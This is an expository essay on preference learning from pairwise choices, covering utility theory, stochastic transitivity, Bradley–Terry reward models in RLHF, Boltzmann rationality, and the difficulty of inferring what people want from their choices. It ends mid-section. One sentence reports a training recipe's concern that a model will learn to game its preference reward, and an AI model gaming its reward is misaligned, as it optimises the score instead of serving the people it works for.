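# Inferring preferences from choices: do learned models recover the rational structure of choice data?

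## Preferences, choices and choice probabilities

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people prefer from their choices. A program fits a model to records of choices, usually between two options at a time, and the model predicts how people would choose in new comparisons. Recommendation systems work this way, and developers of language models use the same method to train them to give answers people like. Comparisons are convenient data because people often find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

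A program that infers preferences from choices has to assume something about how the two are related. The usual assumption is that a person has a full and consistent ranking of the options and departs from it only by random error. Economists, psychologists and statisticians developed the terms for stating this assumption long before anyone trained a neural network on human choices.

### Preference relations and utility

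A preference relation records, for any options A and B, whether an agent holds A to be at least as good as B. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives strict preference and indifference from this comparison. The agent strictly prefers A to B if it holds A to be at least as good as B but not the reverse, and is indifferent between them if it holds each to be at least as good as the other.

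A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. It is transitive if an agent who considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also considers A at least as good as C. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

When preferences have both properties, each option can be represented by a single number. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* state that a relation on a finite set is complete and transitive if and only if there is a function u such that A is at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Economists call u a utility function. One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Any two numbers can be compared, and ≥ is transitive, so a relation that numbers represent in this way must be complete and transitive too.

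For the other half, the notes score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For someone who likes coffee best and is indifferent between tea and water, coffee scores 3, and tea and water each score 2. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity implies that A is also at least as good as everything B's count includes, so A's score cannot be lower. If A is not at least as good as B, completeness implies that B is strictly better. B's count then includes everything in A's count plus B itself, so B's score is higher.

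The recipe fails when preferences are cyclic or incomplete. Suppose the person prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee. Each drink is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2, even though the person has three strict preferences. Or suppose the person cannot compare coffee with tea, and only those two are on offer. Each drink is then at least as good as itself but not the other, so both score 1. In both cases, equal scores wrongly imply that the person is indifferent.

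A utility in this sense represents only the order of preferences. Any transformation that keeps the order gives another valid utility, so scores of 900, 5 and 5 would represent the coffee drinker as well as 3, 2 and 2. The differences between scores don't measure how much the drinker prefers coffee.

A missing comparison between two options is called incomparability, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good either. It is easy to confuse with indifference, because in both cases the person has no favourite. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) illustrates indifference with a shopper who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle. If the red one becomes slightly cheaper, the shopper will buy it. The same person may also have no favourite between a job with better pay and one in the town where her parents live, but a slightly higher salary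 will not settle that choice. If she were indifferent and her preferences were transitive, any improvement to one job would make her prefer it. On the forum LessWrong, niplav represents the difference in a graph with arrows between options: indifference is a pair of arrows, one in each direction, and incomparability is the absence of any arrow.

Some of these gaps can close, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways this happens. In some cases the person already has a full ranking but must think or learn more to discover it, while in others several different rankings could result. Other gaps never close because the person cannot weigh the advantages of the two options against each other. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps do no harm, since someone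 who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

### What choices record

An observer cannot see a person's preferences, only that she took one thing when another was available, and one such choice shows little. Dean gives the example of a customer in a large wine shop who almost certainly does not buy her favourite bottle there, since she has not looked at them all. Indifference causes a deeper difficulty. If an observer may always suppose that the chooser was indifferent, then no set of single choices can conflict with a complete and transitive ranking, because ranking all the options as equally good makes every choice one of the best. Dean concludes that the step from "chose A" to "prefers A" follows from a model of choice and is not self-evident.

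Experiments and annotation tasks often use forced choice, in which the person must pick one option and cannot decline or report a tie. The shopper with the screwdrivers and the woman with the job offers would both have to choose.

Repeated choices provide some of the information that single choices leave out. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, starts from the fact that people who face the same pair several times often do not choose the same option every time, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. He therefore replaces the yes-or-no preference with a choice probability, the proportion of times a person chooses A when offered A and B. The proportions for A and B add up to one, and the person counts as preferring the option they choose more often.

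In machine learning, a choice probability usually comes from many people who each see a pair once, which makes it harder to interpret. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* list three reasons why real choices depart from a consistent ranking: people make mistakes or are uncertain, their preferences may themselves violate the rules of rational choice, and a data set may pool people who want different things. Any of these could produce a choice probability of 70%. It could describe one person who wavers between A and B, or ten people of whom seven would always take A and three would always take B.

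Once the data are probabilities, transitivity needs a probabilistic version. The weakest in common use is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they choose A over C at least half the time. Tversky offered students pairs from a set of five gambles, a to e, in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose, and showed each student every pair 20 times. One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85% and a over c in 70%. All three figures are above one half, so this student's choices among a, b and c satisfy the condition.

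The same student's choices among a, c and e violate weak stochastic transitivity. The student chose a over c in 70% of trials and c over e in 60%, so the condition requires choosing a over e in at least half. The student did so in only 15%. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, with a chosen over c, c over e, and e over a. Tversky selected his eight main participants from 18 because their preliminary choices already suggested this pattern, so the case does not show how common violations are.

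### The Bradley–Terry model

Weak stochastic transitivity concerns only which side of one half a probability falls on. To predict the probability itself, a program needs a formula, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score s and sets

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score increases relative to B's. If A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula depends only on the difference.

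Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the model's history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. One of the routes makes the assumption of "a ranking plus random error" exact. It assumes that, at the moment of choice, a person values each option at its utility plus a random disturbance, independent for each option, and takes the option with the higher value. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like but lopsided curve, the choice probabilities have exactly the Bradley–Terry form. Normally distributed disturbances instead give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose fitted predictions are usually very similar.

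The Bradley–Terry model requires much more than a consistent ordering. The odds of choosing A over B, multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C, must equal the odds of choosing A over C. Tversky's student chose a over b with odds of 3 to 1 and b over c with odds of about 5.7 to 1. Under the model, the odds of choosing a over c should then be about 17 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the student chose a only 70% of the time. Each observed rate rests on only 20 trials, but taken at face value, the rates do not fit the model closely even for the three gambles that this student ordered consistently.

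To find the scores, a program starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the recorded choices. For n recorded comparisons the loss is

L = −(1/n) × the sum over comparisons of log P(chosen option over rejected option),

with P from the formula above and natural logarithms. With the scores of 2.0 and 0.5, a record in which the person chose A adds 0.20 to the sum, and a record in which the person chose B adds 1.70. Each record also pushes the two scores apart or together. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, the weight of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A choice of A, which the model expected, widens the gap with a weight of 0.18. A choice of B narrows it with a weight of 0.82. If people choose A in 82% of cases, the many small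 pushes and the few large ones cancel, and the gap stays at 1.5.

That balance is why the loss can recover choice probabilities from data that record only which option was chosen. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result that, if the true choice probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form and the model is flexible enough to express them, the scores that minimise the expected loss reproduce those probabilities for the pairs that people compare. If the true probabilities do not have that form, which is always the case when they contain a cycle, training moves the model towards the nearest probabilities that do.

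### Reward models

Developers of language models use this loss in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) summarise in three steps in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Developers first train the language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The reward model is normally a language model itself, and its score for an answer is one number that it outputs at the answer's last token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025)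 trained a reward model with 72 billion parameters on 82,000 comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Before training, they dropped about 4,000 of the 40,000 comparisons from one source, those in which annotators had marked the two answers as similar. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use preference rewards only in the last of eight stages, which aims for open-ended quality that no hard check can verify. They see a real risk at this stage that a model will learn to game its reward.

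### Score models and pair models

Every network in the standard recipe is a score model, meaning that it gives each option one number and predicts choices from the difference. Its predicted ordering is always transitive, because if s(A) ≥ s(B) and s(B) ≥ s(C), then s(A) ≥ s(C). A score model trained on the cyclic choices of Tversky's student, or on coin flips, would still order the gambles without a cycle, and so would an untrained one with random starting weights. The ordering is also always complete, because any two scores can be compared. The nearest a score model can get to representing two options as incomparable is to predict 50%, which is also its prediction for a tie.

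A pair model takes two options together and outputs a choice probability for the pair. It has no separate option scores linking its probabilities across pairs, so it can represent a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its extra freedom over a score model grows with the number of options. Five gambles form ten pairs, so a pair model can set ten probabilities independently. A score model sets five scores, but only four are free because adding a constant to all five leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

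Pair models are in use too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a "generative reward model", which reads a conversation with two candidate answers, reasons in writing about their strengths and weaknesses, and then produces a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. The report cites several earlier studies as showing that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. Unlike a score model, the network scores each answer with the rival answer in view, so it may score the same answer differently against another rival. Its output can also depend on which answer comes first, a problem score models do not have, so that the probabilities for "A, then B" and "B, then A" fail to add up to one. To counter this, NVIDIA trained the model on every pair in both orders. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaced the score model used in Nemotron-Cascade with a generative one and compared all pairs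 among the answers to each prompt. It then aggregated the results into reward scores, which would hide any cycle among the comparisons.

Consistency is informative only in a pair model, because a score model with random scores would still be transitive on every triple, leaving ties aside. Even in a pair model, consistency should be compared with a baseline. Three options make three pairs, and if each pair has a winner, there are eight possible patterns of winners, of which six are orderings and two are cycles. A pair model that picked winners at random would therefore look transitive on three quarters of all triples.

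### The data's ordering, the network's and the chooser's

If people have compared enough of the pairs, we can check whether the data have an ordering without using a network, by computing the choice probabilities and looking for cycles. A score model always has an ordering, even before training. To find out whether a pair model has one, we have to query it on all the pairs and count the cycles. The network and the data can differ, since a score model produces an ordering even from cyclic data, and a badly trained pair model can produce cycles from data that had none.

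Neither answer settles whether an ordering reflects the chooser's preferences. An annotator at the end of a long shift might pick the longer of two answers every time. These choices would be perfectly transitive, and any competent network would learn the ordering by length, but the annotator, if asked, would not say that longer answers are better. Conversely, *Transitivity of preferences*, a reappraisal of Tversky's data and of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, argues that choices can violate weak stochastic transitivity without the chooser's preferences being intransitive. Inferring preferences from choices requires a model of the chooser, which is an assumed rule by which preferences produce choices. Choices alone cannot identify that rule, because different preferences under different rules can yield the same behaviour.

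## The assumption about the chooser

A tired annotator who always picks the longer answer makes the same choices as one who prefers long answers. To tell the two apart, a program needs a model of the chooser. It uses this model to work backwards from the choices to the preferences that would have produced them.

Researchers have examined this problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for the result. Someone who wants a machine to imitate a skilled driver can accept any reward function that makes the machine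 drive well, but finding out what the driver cares about requires the right one. A wrong model of the chooser can lead to the wrong reward function even if it predicts the driving perfectly.

### Boltzmann rationality

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beat every alternative by a margin, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. That treats the person as a clear winner at their own game, which real people rarely are. The usual model today allows for mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational chooser picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the option's reward and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the chooser takes the better option. For two options this gives

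P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores s = βr. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write the standard model of human feedback in this form in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit model that economists fit to consumer choices. The standard loss for reward models therefore assumes that people make random errors, and that they make them less often as the difference in reward between the options grows.

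If the earlier scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B are used as rewards, the chooser still takes A 82% of the time with β = 1, about 99% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0. The choices depend only on the product of β and the rewards, so rewards of 1.0 and 0.25 with β = 2 produce the same choices as rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 with β = 1. Both pairs of rewards rank A above B, so developers can simply set β to 1. But rewards of −2.0 and −0.5 with β = −1 also give 82%, and they rank B above A. The program assumes that β is positive, although nothing in the choices rules out a negative β.

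### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a general argument. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The planner takes a reward function as input and outputs a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. An observer can see at most the policy, p(R).

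They then assume the observer knows that policy perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer must split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R, and every pair for which p(R) equals the observed policy fits the evidence equally well. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

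The coffee drinker's choices can illustrate this. Suppose an observer offers three people every pair from coffee, tea and water.

| Chooser | Reward for coffee, tea, water | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3, 2, 1 | takes the drink with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −3, −2, −1 | takes the drink with the lower reward |
| Habitual | 0, 0, 0 | takes the drink that comes first in the alphabet |

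All three choose coffee over tea, tea over water, and coffee over water every time. Their choices are transitive, and a score model trained on any of them would rank coffee highest. If an assistant used the model to order a drink for each person, the rational drinker would get their favorite, the anti-rational drinker would get their least favorite, and the habitual drinker would have been equally happy with anything. A consistent order in someone's choices therefore does not show that the order runs from best to worst.

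Adding drinks to the menu would not resolve the ambiguity. If all three people take apple juice over coffee, the observer can give it a reward of 4 for the rational drinker and −4 for the anti-rational one, while the third chooses alphabetically whatever the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two milder, known ambiguities. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which choices are best, and some uncertainty about rewards disappears once an observer has seen a rational agent in enough different environments. Uncertainty about the planner can remain however many environments the observer sees. It can also lead an assistant to perform badly. By a theorem they take from earlier work, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

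### Why simplicity does not settle it

The anti-rational drinker seems far-fetched, and scientists usually deal with such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that works here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise.

Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy:

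- a planner that outputs the observed policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each thing the person does and 0 for everything else;
- the same planner and reward function with both signs reversed.

On these accounts, the person wants nothing, wants exactly what they do, or fails at everything they attempt. Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function, whatever they are, also fits the person's choices. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

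In the last step of their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an account people would find reasonable is more complex than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the resulting behaviour but not which part of the price was an error. Cultures and individuals differ on what counts as an error, and an individual may change their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that identifying the errors takes information that is not in the policy. If the conjecture is right, a search for the simplest explanation would favour the absurd accounts over the reasonable one.

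The use of program length is open to objection because it depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable account has a one-character name. The authors therefore have to assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short. They also consider counting running time as well as length, but this does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but the authors expect other absurd pairs to replace them, such as ones that treat the person as habitual in half of all situations and as perfectly successful in the rest. The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, but the result about reversed signs does not depend on it.

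### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They see the need for such assumptions as a case of David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be.

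In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples of normative assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Another is that a moral value matters more than a taste when the two conflict. They suggest that programmers may add such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in data. The positive β in the Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption. It excludes the anti-rational drinker. It also excludes the habitual drinker, since a Boltzmann-rational person with equal rewards would choose at random, and the program therefore interprets the habit as a strong taste for coffee.

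Evidence other than choices could sometimes replace an assumption about the chooser. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. She would match the bet in either case, even though she would be hoping for opposite results. If Alice were a program, a reader of her code could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what the corresponding parts of her brain represent.

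Ordinary weaknesses can also produce orderly choices, and they are more common in real choosers than complete anti-rationality, which is rare. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. The chance that a user watches a video to the end is exp(−a − b), where a is the squared distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the squared distance between the video's tricks, such as cliff-hangers, and the user's weaknesses. The value to the user is 10 − 100a, where zero is the value of whatever else the user might have done. If one video has a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, and another has a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the user finishes the first 52% of the time and the second 67%, although the first is worth +5 to them and the second −20.

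In this model, a single number for each video, a + b, determines how often the user finishes it, so the viewing record ranks all the videos without a cycle, but the ranking is wrong for anyone who wants to benefit the user. A system that knew everything about the users and maximised viewing got them to finish 77% of its videos, at an average value of about −2.4. When a system instead chose the videos closest to their tastes, they finished 46%, at an average value of about +3. These figures depend on a formula that gives tastes and weaknesses equal influence, so they are not estimates for any real service.

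### Modelling particular biases

One response is to include people's known weaknesses in the model of the chooser. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) starts with the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats the smoking as a preference would predict this person's behavior well but be wrong about what they value, and more data would only raise the probability it assigns to the wrong conclusion.

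Besides random error, their model allows two departures from rationality. The chooser may have false beliefs, for example that a closed restaurant is open. The chooser may also discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the discounting strength. With k = 1, the chooser prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But the chooser also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 now. When the thirtieth day arrives, the chooser switches to the $100. "Naive" choosers do not foresee such switches, while "sophisticated" ones do and plan around them.

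The researchers place these choosers on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A naive agent who prefers the café takes the shortest route, passes a donut store and gives in. A sophisticated agent with the same preference takes a longer route that avoids the store. The program receives only the paths and calculates how probable different combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error are, given those paths.

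In the main test, the agent ended up at a donut store in two episodes and at the café in one, which it reached by the long route. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because a detour around temptation makes sense only for someone who wants to resist it. The researchers showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% also inferred a preference for the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of seven points. A separate experiment with 120 people, who already knew that the agent liked the café, provides better evidence. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of one route and avoiding it as the best explanation of the other.

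The program also shows when the paths fit several explanations. If the noodle shop is closed and the agent may not know it, the long route could be a failed trip for noodles. When asked to explain the routes without any background, people cited false beliefs or a liking for one particular donut store more often than temptation, and the model ranked these explanations the same way.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite the work as an approach to specific biases. Evans and colleagues get an answer by considering only a few kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational, and by counting the undiscounted utility as the real preference. That second decision favors what a person wants when planning the meal over what the same person wants when smelling the donuts. Many people would agree with it, but the paths could not have established it. The test also compares the program's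 answers with those of onlookers rather than the chooser's, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

Horter and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. They keep the Boltzmann formula but let β vary between comparisons. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and β is the logistic function of k(θ − D), where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. Each comparison's effect on the scores is weighted by β times one minus the predicted probability of the choice, so a comparison with a β of 0.1 never has a weight above 0.1. To test this, the researchers took questions designed to provoke biases and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained with the variable β chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained in the usual way.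 The normative assumptions here come from the questions' answer keys and from a language model's classification of choices as biased. That is reasonable for errors of probability, such as rating a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, but few questions of taste or value have an answer key.

The observer may also have no way to detect the bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability m therefore seems to succeed with probability um + v(1 − m). With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, true rates of 0.8 and 0.4 look like 0.78 and 0.54. Biechy, Li and colleagues prove that this user's choices have exactly the same distribution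 as those of an unbiased user in a world where the true rates are 0.78 and 0.54. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart, however many choices they make. If v is larger than u, the biased user comes to favour the worse option.

They find a way to detect confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad news more the surer they already are. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up and a strongly biased one continues, so the next choice shows which kind of user it is. The method requires spoiling the user's results on purpose. It can also fail for the fixed misperception described above, because if v is zero, both users perceive every forced failure accurately and the test can't distinguish them. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

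### Choosers who are still learning

All these models assume that the chooser has settled preferences and knows, or believes they know, what each option is worth. But someone new to a film service may try comedies and documentaries for weeks before discovering that they like thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences when the person sees the reward of each choice but the observer sees only the choices. The answer depends on how the person learns.

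Suppose first that the observer assumes only that the learner has "no regret", which means that the average gap between the learner's rewards and those of the best single option shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best option by guessing whatever the learner chose last. In total, these guesses miss at most one unit of reward more than the learner's own choices do. The observer cannot in general recover anything else. A learner who has watched thrillers from the first day has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, and also has none if all genres are worth the same. Any estimate of the rewards must be wrong in at least one of these cases, and observing more choices does not reduce the error.

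If the learner is instead Boltzmann-rational, with estimates that approach the true rewards, an observer who knows β can recover the rewards of all the options up to an added constant by counting how often the learner chooses each one and inverting the Boltzmann formula. If the viewer picks thrillers 82% of the time and comedies 18%, the estimated difference in reward is log(0.82/0.18)/β, or about 1.5/β. The observer's average error tends to zero if the learner's error does, but the guarantee is weak for options that the learner rarely picks. The authors conjecture that the observer can also reliably find the best option.

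So a chooser who keeps making mistakes reveals more than one who stops making them, because the rate of mistakes shows how close the alternatives are in reward. This holds only if mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows, which is the Boltzmann assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner is not a model of people's limited reasoning, because the learner must eventually estimate every reward perfectly.

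### How much a wrong model matters

No model of the chooser will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that a Boltzmann model with the wrong rationality parameter, β, still recovers the right ordering, however large the error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because assuming the wrong β only rescales the reward, and that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a slight error causes very little loss.

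These results apply when the observer has plenty of data. With less data, β matters more. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this by simulating choosers at four levels of rationality and analysing each with all four values of β. Assuming slightly too little rationality worked better than assuming too much, and with few observations, deliberately underestimating it worked best. This is probably because, when choices are assumed to be near-perfect, every mistake counts as strong evidence about the rewards.

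Errors in other parts of the model can be much more serious. When choices come in sequences, the Boltzmann formula uses the expected total reward that follows from an action, which depends on how the chooser discounts the future and on what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate prove that if the program has the discount rate even slightly wrong, it can no longer guarantee a reward function close to the true one. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, and the program cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5. The same holds if the program is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

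For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 9,000 for entering a room and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone who multiplies the value of the next step by 0.9, the two cancel. For someone who multiplies it by 0.91, each visit has a net value of −100. A program that assumes 0.9 cannot infer from behaviour whether the reward function contains such pairs of rewards and penalties. If the true figure is 0.91, they no longer cancel, and because they can be arbitrarily large, the program's error can be too.

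Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward, but their construction distorts the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the program happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. They show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if the person's choices respond smoothly to rewards, in a sense they call strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla would never switch to vanilla because chocolate got better.

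The researchers tested this with simulated agents that were short-sighted or misjudged the effects of their actions, and with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards one that imitated the real players, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily. They saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a large error in the inferred reward.

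Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, although two functions can be close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They add that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues' experiments also had only one unknown number each, such as the position of the pad, so they could not include rewards that cancel out. However, Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case among all possible reward functions, so they show that a guarantee is missing, not that a typical inference goes wrong. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting the allowed reward functions might avoid some of the problem. An annotator who compares two finished answers takes no sequence of actions, so errors about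 discounting need not arise there in the same way.

Systematic mistakes can arise in any kind of choice, and treating them as random error distorts the inferred preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated choosers with several kinds of irrationality and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model and once with a Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One of their agents looks only a few steps ahead, so it walks to a small nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the distant reward cannot be much better.

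The program can make a similar error about which options the person considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this wrongly infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the shopper's choice is, by their true preferences, the worst of the options the robot assumes they considered, so the robot's estimate shifts strongly towards the opposite of those preferences. A reward model faces the same problem when an annotator chooses the first of two long answers without reading the second.

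## When a cycle in the data is a cycle in the preferences

The models of the chooser described so far give every option a reward, so they assume that people have a complete and transitive ranking of the options and sometimes choose against it by mistake. A cycle in the choices seems to contradict this assumption. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of rewards can make the chosen option's reward higher in every pair.

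A record of choices can contain a cycle even if nobody has cyclic preferences. Someone may press the wrong button or rank the options differently on Monday and Friday, or the record may pool several people who disagree. There is reason to think that one person, at one time, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A only if these explanations fail. More data will average out random errors, and a separate model for each person will deal with disagreement, but someone with cyclic preferences has no ranking for a model to recover.

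### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three people choose from every pair of A, B and C, and each follows a fixed ranking.

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

Suppose three people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of them choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the majority choices form a cycle. Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

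One person can produce the same figures. In *Transitivity of preferences*, the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The student begins to doubt her rationality. She explains that she always picks the place closer to where she teaches that day, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her preferences on any one day follow distance, so they don't form a cycle.

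Both examples are mixtures of transitive orders. A mixture gives each possible ranking a probability, and the probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. The formula is the same whether the rankings belong to different people or to one person on different days. Economists get the same choice probabilities from random utility models, in which the value of each option varies and the person chooses the option with the highest value at the time. The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model, but the random variation in value is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, so the model cannot produce a majority cycle.

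### The triangle test

A mixture of transitive orders can violate weak stochastic transitivity, but it cannot produce just any choice probabilities. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". No ranking satisfies all three, because that would be a cycle, and no ranking violates all three, because that would be the reverse cycle. Every ranking therefore satisfies one or two of them, and the average over any mixture of rankings must also lie between one and two:

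1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

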